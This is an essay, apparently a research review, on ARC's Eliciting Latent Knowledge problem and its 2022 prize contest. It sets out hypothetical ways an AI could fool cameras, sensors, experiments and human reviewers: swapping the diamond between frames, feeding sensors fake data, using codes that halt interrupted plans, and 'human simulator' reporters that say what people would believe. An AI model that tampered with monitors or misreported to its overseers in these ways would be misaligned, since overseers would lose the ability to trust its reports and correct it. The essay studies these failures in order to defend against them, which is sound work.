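A contestant who had proposed a similar scheme wrote a detailed rebuttal. In the contestant's version, a separate AI would write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor, and the predictor would be told that someone was carrying them out. The scenario given to the predictor would then include the sensor in the building, so the predictor wouldn't have to forecast readings from a sensor that doesn't exist. Engineers could test each design beforehand in situations they already understood.

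The contestant also thought it was possible to cover every relevant kind of sensor. Sensors differ in the type of signal they detect, its strength and wavelength, how closely the detectors are packed, and a few other respects, so the number of kinds is large but finite. Some sensors could include an action, such as sending a bystander into the diamond room and filming what happens. An AI that the contestant called the "terrifier" would look for the readings most likely to make people reject the plan and explain in under five pages how to interpret them.

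The short explanation matters because a search for alarming readings can also find false alarms. Suppose a harmless plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an alarming reading on any given sensor. A search over a million possible sensors would then find about ten such readings, and the owner would reject the plan. A committee that could check the terrifier's reasoning might dismiss these readings, as the contestant hoped, but only if it understood the sensors well enough to tell a false alarm from a real one.

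The rebuttal largely answers ARC's first objection, because the predictor no longer has to model a sensor that is absent according to its own information. It is weaker against the second, because a predicted world that includes a newly built sensor also includes whatever the AI's plan would do to that sensor. The contestant replied that a small enough sensor would detect the tampering before the tampering reached it, and asked for a specific example of something that no small set of advanced sensors could reveal. When ARC published the contest results, it kept its position and referred readers to its earlier counterexamples. The two sides still disagree about whether tampering can go undetected by every possible measurement.

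### Whether some experiment would always expose the trick

ARC's example of such tampering is an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of a cracking shell and quickly make a yolk. Sufficiently sophisticated machines could reproduce the result of almost any experiment.

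The contestant who wrote the rebuttal doubted that the machines could get that far unnoticed. The machines have to start somewhere, and before they have spread through the room, a tiny sensor in the right place should be able to detect them. The predictor would have to work out these early stages anyway to forecast what the sensors show later.

Another participant, who wanted the AI to propose experiments, had a more general reason for doubt. If people are wrong about what kind of world they are in, the error should show up in something they can observe. The AI would therefore look for an experiment that people can understand and carry out, but whose result would be very different from what they confidently predict. If it can find one, the owner should assume that the AI has a way to fool people, and should reject the plan.

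A reply pointed out that people who understand the world much less well than the AI will always be confidently wrong about something. They might expect a mixture of a thousand chemicals to do nothing, while the AI knows that it would produce proteins that copy themselves. The result would surprise them even if the diamond were safe. The owner could rule out complicated experiments, but would then miss any trick that only a complicated experiment could reveal. For example, telling a good replica from a real diamond might require an imaging technique that the owner doesn't understand.

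The participant agreed that the experiments should aim specifically at tampering, but noticed that the original scheme only needs predictions, whereas training the AI to propose these experiments requires somebody to carry out plans, including ones that lose the diamond, and then run the experiments.

The Alignment Research Center adds several ways for experiments to fail. The AI may have tampered with the instruments that record the results, possibly in ways that no available action can repair. It may also have tampered with the actuators needed to run the experiment, or incapacitated the person who was going to run it. Needing the equipment for its own work wouldn't necessarily stop the AI, because it could build other tools, or alter a camera so that the video looks harmless to people but still carries the information the AI needs.

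An AI asked for evidence of tampering could also propose an experiment that tampers with a working camera and then reveals it. The owner might try to correct for this by measuring how many steps it takes to produce alarming evidence, on the theory that revealing an old trick is quicker than creating a new one. ARC gives an example in which this test fails. Suppose that after 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering, it takes *N* steps to undo the trick and reveal it. A trick that took 200 steps takes only 10 to reveal, so the test works. But a trick that took 2,100 steps takes 200 to reveal, while creating and revealing new tampering in an honest vault takes little more than 100. If the old trick also hides new ones, alarming evidence will take longest to produce in the vault with the most tampering, and the owner will judge that vault the safest.

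The owner could instead interrupt a plan halfway, before the instruments are compromised, or look for similar plans whose tampering is easy to see. ARC's counterexample is a plan that works only if nobody changes it. The AI computes a short code that depends on every one of its next 50,000 commands. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless the commands match the code. If one command in the middle is changed, the AI shuts down and the owner never sees the tampering.

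ARC agrees that beliefs must make some difference to what people can expect to observe, but thinks a camera's output can still lose all connection with reality. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan that does this to every sensor. It feeds them exactly the data they would have recorded if the AI had done nothing, so their readings contain no sign of the tampering.

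The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. It is hard to believe that stealing a diamond could leave no physical trace anywhere, and the doubters are right to ask how the tiny machines would get started without being noticed. But a trace doesn't protect the diamond unless the owner can find it, which takes an experiment that people can think of, carry out with equipment that still works, and interpret correctly. The doubters have made some of ARC's examples look far-fetched, but they haven't shown that such tampering is impossible, as the worst-case standard requires.

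### What the prize contest showed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already published counterexamples to sensor-based proposals when it invited entries for its 2022 prize contest, and it told contestants that new entries had to deal with the existing counterexamples. It had paid for several earlier ideas, including ones about extra sensors and experiments. The maximum prize was $50,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that an early round considered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000.

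The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose 32 of the 197 proposals for prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 for honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already listed, but it didn't have to solve the whole problem. ARC had a further counterexample to each of the main types of winning proposal.

None of the prize-winning types of proposal relied on adding or improving sensors. Most were ways to train or test the reporter, such as rewarding it when its answers were useful to another AI. Near the end of its results, ARC briefly addressed proposals to add sensors, place them at random or make them harder to tamper with. It referred to its earlier counterexamples and said it was generally interested in situations where people cannot prevent sensor tampering.

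The results are therefore little guide to how well better sensors would protect a real vault. ARC wanted a method that would still work after the sensors had failed, and it warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. In its counterexamples post, ARC had also acknowledged that the hopes behind extra sensors and experiments might prove correct in practice.

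## Whether the AI knows the diamond is gone, and whether it can be trained to say so

ARC would rather ask the AI about the diamond than try to build a sensor that nobody can fool. If people could trust the AI's answer about whether the footage shows what is really in the room, they could reject every plan for which the answer was "no", even if they didn't understand how the camera was fooled. This only works if the AI contains the answer and engineers can train it to give that answer.

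### The argument that the AI knows

Christiano and colleagues think that the AI does contain the answer. Their argument has three premises:

- The predictor forecasts the footage correctly even for plans that tamper with the camera.
- It could not do so unless something in its computation represented the tampering.
- A predictor that represents the tampering has the information that the diamond is gone.

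In one possible plan, a very fast robotic arm lifts the diamond off its pedestal, drops it down a chute to the waiting robber and puts a glass copy in its place, all between two camera frames. The robber then leaves. Because the camera shows a stone on the pedestal throughout, the plan scores close to 1.

The predictor will sometimes be wrong. It might expect a trapdoor to stop the robber when the hinge will actually jam. The diamond is then lost, and no reporter could have warned the owner, because no part of the AI contained the information. But this is an ordinary mistake, and the camera will show the empty pedestal. The argument concerns plans where the predictor foresaw that the footage would look good.

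The predictor can also forecast the footage correctly while being wrong about what will happen. It might expect the arm to polish the diamond and put it back, which would produce the same footage as the swap. This would take a lot of luck, since an arm that swaps stones by accident is unlikely to leave a perfect picture.

A more serious possibility is that the predictor uses a shortcut. Suppose one command always came before a steady picture of a diamond in the training footage. The predictor could learn that pattern and forecast correctly without representing an arm or a glass copy. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to use rules of thumb like this sometimes. But such a rule works only for tricks that resemble the ones in the training data. The search goes through plans that nobody has tried, and the predictor needs something closer to a model of the room to forecast a new trick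 correctly.

A predictor that models the tampering is more likely to also model the missing diamond with some tricks than with others. In the glass-copy plan, the predictor has to account for the diamond's removal, because otherwise it would forecast two stones on the pedestal. But if a photograph covers the lens, the footage no longer depends on the room, so the predictor can forecast it perfectly without working out whether the robber succeeded. Training doesn't push the predictor to work this out unless the photograph might later fail, as the ripped screen did.

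In that case the AI would contain the information that the camera no longer shows the room, but perhaps not that the diamond is gone. The owner can still reject the plan because of the photograph. The argument therefore better supports the claim that the AI knows the picture is false than the claim that it knows where the diamond is.

### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect to find one until they have solved the problem. An appendix to their report lists seven informal signs that an AI knows its answer is wrong. The table applies these signs to the glass-copy plan, in a case where people ask whether the diamond is on the pedestal and the reporter answers "yes".

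| Sign that the AI knows better | In the glass-copy plan |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the world | It is about where a stone is |
| The reporter's answer is very different from the better one | "Yes" instead of "no" |
| The fact has visible effects that people roughly understand | A diamond on the pedestal reflects light into the lens |
| The AI understands how people use the words, and answers correctly when people can judge the case | It can predict what people would say about diamonds and fakes, even in made-up cases |
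| The fact matters for the AI's training task | If the diamond had stayed, the camera would show two stones |
| Something in the AI's computation tracks the fact, and this improves its forecasts | Some internal value changes when the arm removes a stone |
| Because of that same feature, the forecast fits the real world much better than a world where the reporter's answer is true | One stone is the right forecast, and would be wrong if the diamond had stayed |

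The photograph plan can show all seven signs if people ask whether the camera is filming the room. If they ask whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the last three may be missing, because the footage would be the same whether or not it was there.

Christiano and colleagues treat these signs as strong evidence. They don't claim that an AI must show all seven to know something, and they accept that someone might construct a case where an AI shows all seven but still doesn't really know. Human judgment would have to settle such a case.

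### Whether the reporter reads the right part of the AI

The AI might have the information somewhere the reporter can't read it. In ARC's simplified picture, the predictor first works out what is going on and then turns the result into a video, and the reporter reads the result of the first stage. A reader in the contest's discussion thread asked what would happen if the video stage also did substantial computation. If that stage worked out the swap, the AI as a whole would know that the diamond was gone, but even an honest reporter would not. The reader wondered whether keeping the video stage small would solve this.

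Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that a real model need not divide into these stages. Their formal statement of the problem is about what the whole model knows, so a method that attached the reporter in the wrong place would fail. The reader's objection is therefore a problem for the design of the reporter and doesn't refute the argument that the AI knows. Engineers could let the reporter read all of the predictor's internal values, as one of ARC's later proposals does.

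Even then, some information could be hard to read. While making a forecast, the predictor might train a small model of its own, for instance of how objects in this particular room interact. This inner model would store what it learned in a new form each time, so the reporter would have to learn to read it again for every forecast. Christiano and colleagues had some ideas for handling this but knew very little about how hard it would be.

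### Two reporters that answer differently

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with scenes that people understand. A weak AI runs the vault, and when people are confident they know what happened, they answer questions about it. Engineers then train the reporter to match those answers and hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes that people don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. To make the difference precise, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for their values and arrows showing which variables depend on which. The two networks can have very different variables: the predictor's might record what is at every point in space, while a person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside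 the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

Suppose people ask both reporters whether the diamond is still in the vault after the arm has swapped it for the glass copy.

The direct translator answers from what the predictor has inferred about the vault. It searches the points in space, finds the diamond at coordinates inside the robber's pack, sets the person's variable for the diamond's location to "in a robber's pack", and answers "no".

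The human simulator takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor, and works out what a person who had seen them would believe. That person would see a stone on the pedestal in every frame and nothing suspicious among the plan's thousands of commands, so the simulator answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there.

People trained the human simulator to give the answers they would give, and it does so without trying to deceive anyone. But if the owner relies on it to screen plans, the search can again find a plan that gets a good rating by fooling people, so adding the reporter has achieved nothing.

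### How the two reporters score in training

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes, all correctly. The direct translator, which reports what happened, scores 1,000 because the labels are correct. The human simulator, which reports what people would say, also scores 1,000 because the labels are what people said. Since the scores are equal, they don't favor either one in training.

Now suppose the raters mislabel five of the scenes because a reflection on the pedestal looks like a diamond. The human simulator predicts these mistakes, gives the same wrong answers and still scores 1,000. The direct translator gives the true answers and scores 995, so training now favours the human simulator. This happens only if the mistakes are predictable. If the raters pressed the wrong key five times at random, the human simulator would also score about 995.

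Christiano and colleagues think engineers could deal with such errors. They could penalise an answer only when a person is confident another is better, or train a second AI to point out how the person might be wrong. They could also look for the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter, and recheck or discard them. Needing fewer examples would also help, because if people mislabel one scene in 100,000, a set of 10,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of containing no errors, while a set of a billion would contain about 10,000.

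But even perfect labels would fit both reporters equally well. A reader in the discussion thread imagined two worlds to illustrate this. In one, people who ask "Is there a diamond in the room?" want to know about the room. In the other, they use the same words to ask what they themselves believe. If nobody in either world can construct a scene where the two meanings lead to different answers, both worlds will produce the same training set. A method that uses only the labels would then give both worlds the same reporter, which would be wrong for one of them. The reader added that the model might also have trained on science-fiction novels, which could give it other clues about what people mean.

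### Staging thefts to get better labels

To break the tie, engineers need scenes that would fool an observer but whose true outcome someone knows. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scenes. The operator knows what the plan was meant to do, so the labels are correct even when every observer is wrong.

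Suppose the operator stages 1,000 thefts, each using one of the hundred software weaknesses from the earlier example, chosen at random. A human simulator that models an observer who checks three random weaknesses would recognise the tampering in about 30 thefts. The direct translator would recognise it in all 1,000 if the predictor had worked out each trick. Training would therefore strongly favour the direct translator over this human simulator.

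The staged thefts would not give the direct translator an advantage over a better human simulator. Suppose the reporter simulates an observer who patiently checks all hundred weaknesses. The observer will always find the one the operator used, because a person can understand each trick once they have thought of it, so this reporter also scores 1,000. It might miss a trick that is too hard to work out, but then the predictor has probably missed it as well, in which case the direct translator will also be wrong.

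The two reporters give different answers only when the AI uses an attack that no person understands, such as the one that exploits an unknown fact about transistors. The direct translator reports the tampering. The improved human simulator checks the hundred known weaknesses, finds that the plan uses none of them, and answers that the camera is fine. Staging more attacks wouldn't help, because no operator could plan one of this kind.

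A reader in the discussion thread proposed training the reporter against a series of observers. Engineers would first use labels from someone easy to fool and penalise the reporter severely if it imitated that person. They would repeat this with slightly stronger observers until they reached ordinary human ability, hoping that the reporter would learn never to deceive anybody. This might work, but a reporter that imitated someone better informed than all of these observers would also pass every round, and it would fail on the first trick that person couldn't understand.

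The operator could get help from other AI systems that do experiments and explain what they find. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work well. Christiano and colleagues still see a possible failure, because for some kinds of knowledge, training a predictor might take much less computing power than discovering and explaining the facts. They compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. If the explanations take far more computing power, a competitor who skips them will have the more capable AI, and its predictor will use facts that nobody has explained to the operator.

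When the Alignment Research Center announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem. It thought engineers would probably also have to look at the model's structure and reward or penalise the model for how it reaches its answers.

### Penalising reporters for how they reach an answer

A human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the scene, while a direct translator only has to encode how the predictor represents the things people ask about. Engineers might therefore penalise complicated or slow reporters, hoping that training will then favour the direct translator.

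This works if the predictor's concepts are close to human ones. But if the predictor tracks individual atoms, a reporter that finds a person or a diamond among them might be more complicated, and slower, than one that simulates an observer. Christiano and colleagues admit this example "isn't particularly realistic". They are more hopeful about the penalty on slowness, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would give the direct translator a large enough advantage.

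They also propose penalising a reporter for relying on values that the predictor computes late. The predicted video comes last, because once the predictor has it there is nothing left to compute. A human simulator needs the video, whereas a direct translator needs only what the predictor worked out on the way there. The penalty for an answer is

cost = predictor's work to compute the values the reporter reads + reporter's own work.

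Without the second term, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the later work for free.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor does 1,000 units of work to produce the video, and that the first 400 determine what happens to the diamond. The direct translator reads the result at that point and does 50 units of its own, for a total of 450. The human simulator needs the finished video and does 20 units of its own, for a total of 1,020. If both answer every training question correctly, the direct translator receives a much smaller penalty.

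### The robber who fixes the camera first

ARC's counterexample is a third reporter that needs less computation than either of these. It answers "safe" and stops computing as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is.

Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and is skilled enough to leave no clue. The robber will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it is already clear that people won't believe there has been a theft, but the predictor has not yet worked out whether there will be one. The third reporter stops at this point and answers that the diamond is safe, which is wrong if the robber goes on to steal it.

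If the predictor works out this tampering after 200 units, and the third reporter uses 60 more looking for reasons to stop, the third reporter's answer takes 260 units, compared with 450 for the direct translator's. In an ordinary scene, where people's beliefs are not settled early, the third reporter's search for a reason to stop is wasted, and its answer takes 460 units, 10 more than the direct translator's.

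| Scene | Direct translator | Third reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Camera works normally | 450 | 460 |
| Robber has already fixed the camera | 450 | 260 |

The third reporter uses less computation on average if the robber fixes the camera in more than 5% of the training scenes. It also has to answer correctly in those scenes, which it does whenever the robber then leaves without the diamond. With a larger predictor, it needs fewer such scenes. If the predictor used a hundred times more computation and the reporters' own computation stayed the same, about one scene in 2,000 would be enough. Christiano and colleagues make the same point without numbers, writing that when the predictor takes a lot of computation to run, even a small chance of stopping early can justify a long search for a reason to stop.

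The AI could do the same thing as the robber, so the problem could matter in practice even if the robber seems peculiar. If this reporter screens the plans, the search will favour plans that tamper with the camera before anything happens to the diamond, because the reporter will label those safe.

A reader complained that the counterexample requires tampering in the training data. In the invented figures, if every training scene has a working camera, the third reporter takes 10 more units each time and gains nothing, so training should favour the direct translator. The reader thought it would be cleaner to assume no tampering in the training data, since the whole problem would be much easier if untampered data were enough to solve it. The reader also offered a replacement counterexample.

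Suppose that, without any tampering, the camera accidentally freezes on a picture of the diamond on some quiet nights when nobody comes to steal it. People correctly label these scenes "safe". The predictor predicts early on that people will see a diamond, but it has to work through the rest of the night to determine that no thief comes. The third reporter skips that work and still gives the right answer. An owner could try to remove such nights from the data, but would first have to notice that the camera had frozen.

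When the Alignment Research Center opened its contest, it told entrants to assume that such situations occur, and that an AI can sometimes predict what people will believe before it has worked out the truth.

Some entrants tried to exploit a different weakness of the human simulator. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts to hide a theft behind a fake screen, taking one second to put it up the first time and halving the time with each attempt. The screen goes up entirely between two camera frames only on the tenth attempt. The direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, since almost the same thing happened in the room. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. Engineers could penalise a reporter whose answer changes abruptly when the predictor's internal values barely change.

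ARC replied that a small change in those values need not mean a small change in the vault. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, a tiny edit like adding the word "not" would reverse a sentence's meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too, and the penalty might even favour the human simulator.

### Whether the problem is impossible

One contestant argued that no training method could succeed without giving up one of ARC's assumptions. The contestant reduced the vault to two true-or-false variables. The observable is whether there seems to be a diamond on the pedestal, and the secret is whether that diamond is a fake. The AI has access to both, but people see only the observable, and the training data can contain only what people know. The AI should answer "yes" when there seems to be a diamond and it is real, and "no" otherwise.

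People can't tell the real diamonds from the fakes, so they label both the same way. If engineers changed the training data to make the AI sometimes answer "no" when it saw a diamond, the change would apply equally to real diamonds and fakes. The contestant concluded that the AI couldn't learn the right answers unless the training data showed which diamonds were real.

Someone in the thread replied that this simplification had removed what makes the problem solvable. In the vault, the secret is a sequence of events too long and complicated for people to follow, but people can follow short, simple sequences. If an arm carries a glass copy across the room in full view and swaps it for the diamond, people can label the result correctly. The AI may be able to learn from many such cases what makes a diamond a fake, and apply this to cases too complicated for people. The simplified version has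 only two true-or-false facts, so it has no simple cases to learn from.

The contestant answered that the simplification was meant to show that any progress requires relaxing some assumption. The contestant is right about the two-fact version. The reply shows that success is possible in the full vault but not how to achieve it, because a human simulator would also label all the simple cases correctly. Generalising is harder still under the standard set by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which asks for methods that work even if the undetectable tricks have nothing in common, as far as people can understand, with the detectable ones.

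Another critic made a related objection after the contest. A member of ARC had put the chance of a complete, worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and said that ARC was unlikely to settle for an easier version of the problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. The critic thought this was a mistake because training data usually fit many different models, so engineers have to assume something about the structure of the right one, and they can't do that if their method has to work for every possible predictor.

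This is a reasonable argument for studying particular kinds of predictor, but it doesn't prove that the general problem is impossible. A method could adapt to whatever structure the predictor has, as the penalty on late computation is meant to do. That penalty fails for a specific reason, and another penalty might work.

### What ARC has not shown

ARC has not shown that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues write that when the two reporters fit the labels equally well, it is "not obvious" which one gradient descent would find. (Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which changes a model in small steps to reduce its errors.) They think it plausible at first sight that the simplest training method would work, because the predictor has to understand the scene to forecast it, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural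 way to answer questions.

The case for the human simulator is equally incomplete. Mislabelled scenes would favour it, but engineers might remove most of them. It might be simpler than the direct translator, but this depends on how the predictor represents the world. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose its examples to make translation difficult, and it says that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". ARC's counterexamples can't show how likely a particular reporter is to be wrong.

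Christiano and colleagues say that if somebody gave them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters, using different penalties and sources of labels, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that gives an alarming answer no person would have given is probably not a human simulator, so the owner should listen to it even if all the others disagree. This stops working if engineers reward the reporters for raising alarms or for being different from one another.

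Suppose each of ten reporters has a 20% chance of being a direct translator. If the chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one is. But the reporters all learn to answer questions about the same predictor, and they learn mostly from people who share the same blind spots. If whatever makes one reporter a human simulator makes them all human simulators, the chance of getting at least one direct translator is still only 20%.

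## Seeing the diamond for the normal reason or for some other reason

Engineers can train a reporter only on cases that people can label, and a human simulator fits those labels as well as an honest reporter does. In 2022, ARC described an approach that doesn't involve questioning the AI. The owner starts from trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is safe, and works out why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. For a new plan, the owner checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast, and rejects the plan if it doesn't.

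In the trusted cases, the diamond appears on screen for the normal reason, which is that it is in the room and the camera films it. Mechanistic anomaly detection means checking whether a new output arises by the same mechanism. Its appeal is that the owner doesn't have to discover the trick behind an attack, such as an unknown fact about transistors, as long as the test can detect that the diamond is on screen for some reason other than being in the room.

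### What an explanation has to cover

ARC wants to explain why the predictor forecasts a steady diamond in terms of the predictor's internal values and the situations it receives. It is also true that the predictor makes this forecast because engineers trained it to match real footage, and real diamonds stay put. But the same training explains why the predictor correctly forecasts a faked picture, so this explanation doesn't help tell the two cases apart.

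An explanation of the footage has to account for the particular pattern of millions of pixels in the picture, the agreement between views from different cameras, and the way the diamond keeps its place and appearance from frame to frame. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that persists, while a more detailed one might track atoms and light, so that the diamond's persistence follows from many smaller facts.

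ARC hopes to find a heuristic argument that such a predictor will forecast a steady diamond. This is weaker than a proof, which nobody expects to find. To make a heuristic argument, you assume that quantities are unrelated until you have a reason to connect them, and you add the reasons one at a time. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of this kind of explanation, and most of what follows assumes that somebody will find one.

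The formal version starts with a function *f*, which takes an input *x* and returns a number. For the vault, *x* can be a starting situation and a plan, and *f(x)* the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe. *D* is the trusted set of inputs, and E[*f*] is the average of *f* over *D*. Given a new input *x\**, ARC asks how much of

*f(x\*)* − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary within *D*, and how much comes from new ones.

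Say the average over *D* is 0.80, because some robbers get past the doors. The table splits the difference for three hypothetical plans.

| New plan | *f(x\*)* | Difference from average | Normal mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut a stronger door | 0.99 | +0.19 | +0.19 | 0 |
| Cover the lens with a photograph | 0.99 | +0.19 | −0.80 | +0.99 |
| Cover it with a photograph that often slips | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | +0.80 |

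Once a photograph covers the lens, the real diamond no longer affects the picture, so the normal mechanism's contribution falls from 0.80 to zero and the photograph accounts for the whole result. The total in the last row is exactly average, so it would not reveal anything unusual on its own. The method therefore depends on splitting the total into the contribution from each cause.

### Why this is not outlier detection

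Ordinary outlier detection looks for inputs that are unlike the rest of the data. If a robber in a diving suit arrives during an earthquake and falls through the usual trapdoor, an outlier detector may well flag the scene, even though the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. A plan made of familiar commands might pass the detector and still corrupt the camera. ARC is looking for inputs that *f* handles in an unusual way, however ordinary or odd they look. *MAD Agenda* treats this as an open problem and also warns against confusing it with detecting inputs from outside the usual distribution.

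*Causal Characterization of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) draws a related statistical distinction within the data, between values that were recorded incorrectly and values that are unusual because the process behind them changed. The paper points out that recording errors can often be corrected safely. The vault's owner can't count on that, because the false reading is the danger and nobody may know what the true one was. Another difference is that ARC's method looks for the change inside the predictor's computation rather than in the data.

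### A swap, a tampered camera and a perfect copy

One possible predictor models atoms and light. In trusted cases, the picture stays the same because the diamond's atoms stay in the same arrangement and keep reflecting light in the same way. ARC tests this explanation against three hypothetical thefts.

A robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake between two camera frames. The picture doesn't change, but no single arrangement of atoms produced both frames. The frames match because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in nearly the same way.

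If the robber tampers with the camera, the explanation fails at a later step, because the light from the pedestal no longer produces the picture.

The hard case is a replica with every atom in the same position as in the original diamond. The explanation no longer holds, even though the arrangement on the pedestal is the same before and after the theft. The explanation includes why the arrangement lasts, which is that small disturbances lack the energy to push the atoms out of place. Here an enormous disturbance removed all of them, and the arrangement came back only because somebody rebuilt it.

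These verdicts depend on the predictor. A crude predictor might follow the rule that whatever is on the pedestal in one frame is also there in the next. If it used that rule to predict the footage of a swap, it would be right by luck, and the test would find nothing unusual in its computation.

### Defining theft by its mechanism

It may be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. ARC therefore suggests that we could define "not stealing the diamond" as any action after which the diamond still appears for the normal reason.

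This would save the owner from having to tell the AI what a diamond is or what counts as the same one. It works well for the thefts above, but it covers only what the camera was filming and only for as long as the forecast runs. The normal reason would still hold throughout the forecast if a robber waited until an hour after it ended, chipped a piece off the back of the stone, or forged the deed of ownership and left the stone where it was. The normal reason can also fail without a theft, as when a jeweller lifts the diamond out for cleaning and replaces it between frames. ARC says the wording doesn't matter to it in the end, because its real concern is whether people are safe.

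ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the same standard to strawberries. A berry that a robot picks from a field should count as real, and a laboratory imitation should not. But an atom-for-atom replica also fails, as does a berry from a plant that somebody grew by sequencing a strawberry's genome and synthesising a copy. Most people would probably call that last berry a strawberry, but it fails because its genes occur together only because a machine copied them, which is an unusual reason.

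The post's author at first thought the verdict on the atomic replica was a bug, but later came to think it was right, because an AI asked to move you across town should not kill you and assemble a perfect copy at the other end.

### Two sensors and a glider

The main example in that post is the Game of Life, which is much simpler than a vault. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In empty space it reappears after four steps, one square to the right and one down.

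Some scientists watch this world through two sensors, A and B, which lie on a diagonal 25 cells apart. A glider takes 100 steps to get from one to the other. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two had nothing to do with each other, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on

0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001%

of steps. The scientists see this paired pattern on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They don't know the rules of the grid or what a glider looks like, but they guess that something travels from A to B. They also have a model that has learned to reproduce the sensor readings. ARC supposes that it does so by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the rules for 1,000 steps.

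The explanation of the excess starts by treating every cell as independent of the others. Under this assumption, the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. The approximation is poor because neighbouring cells soon become strongly correlated. It also makes the two sensors independent, so it predicts only the chance rate of 0.0001%.

The next step adds gliders as a reason for the pattern. The starting grid contains a glider at a given place about 0.004% of the time. The cells ahead of it are probably empty, and if they are, it crosses A and then B 100 steps later. This raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is forty times the chance rate but less than half of what the scientists observe. Part of the gap comes from gliders that form after the start, which this argument leaves out.

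The explanation can be used to test any new case. If the five cells appeared and nothing got in their way, a glider caused the pattern. Otherwise, it was a coincidence or something else. By the scientists' figures, about one pattern in a hundred should be a coincidence. In this small world, they could read the explanation and see what a glider is. For a model with trillions of internal values, they would need a computer to run the whole check, and ARC is looking for a way to do that.

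### More than one reason

A better explanation would list several ways for the pattern to arise. One way in ARC's example is an "acorn", another small group of cells, which grows and might occasionally set off both sensors. The rates below are ARC's, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Cause of the pattern | Rate | Share of patterns | Share of the excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 0.004% | 97.5% | 99.975% |
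| Coincidence | 0.0001% | 2.4% | 0 |
| Acorn | 0.000001% | 0.02% | 0.025% |

A test that accepted every cause on the list would accept acorns and coincidences too. Coincidences are easy to exclude, because they contribute nothing to the excess that made the scientists suspect a glider. To exclude acorns, the scientists require an explanation to account for, say, at least 99.9% of the excess in the trusted cases. They flag a new case if any explanation meets this requirement without covering that case. An explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for 99.975% of the excess, so they flag a pattern caused by an acorn. An ordinary glider passes, because an explanation that leaves out gliders would account for almost none of the excess.

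ARC had hoped that the simplest adequate explanation would leave out the rare causes by itself. ARC still thinks this approach works better than the penalties on reporters, but not in every case.

The vault's owner can use the same rule when the trusted set is not perfectly clean. Suppose there are *N* separate reasons why the diamond appears safe, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that together they account for no more than a small share ε of the trusted cases. ARC calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if its probabilities add up to at least

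(1 − ε) × (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

The owner rejects a new plan if any plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe.

In an invented example, the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases because nobody came (90%), a door held (9%), a trapdoor worked (0.9%) or somebody tampered with the camera unnoticed (0.1%). If ε is 0.2%, the owner can leave out the tampering but none of the honest reasons, so the rule rejects that kind of tampering and accepts the trapdoor. If tampering really made up 0.5% of the cases, an ε of 0.2% would be too small, and the owner would be treating tampering as a normal reason. Raising ε to 1% fixes that, but the rule then rejects the trapdoor as well, because the owner can also leave out a reason that accounts for only 0.9% of the cases.

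Even a trusted set with no tampering doesn't entirely avoid the issue, since the predictor may still have given tampering a small probability in those cases. There may also be very many honest reasons. ARC imagines a billion equally important ones, with ε at one in a billion. Any one of them could then be left out, so every honest plan would look suspicious. ARC thinks this is manageable, either by making ε smaller or by having the AI choose plans whose reasons are about as varied as those in the trusted set.

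If the owner could divide reasons up at will, the rule would be useless because it would reject every plan. Every robbery has some rare feature, such as happening at 3:17 on a leap day. The owner could split "doors stop robbers" into "doors stop robbers at that moment" and "doors stop robbers at all other times", then drop the first half. The rest would still explain nearly every trusted case but not the new one. ARC hopes to prevent this by taking one explanation and allowing only the parts it already contains, since an explanation of why doors stop robbers has no part about leap days.

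### Harmless changes

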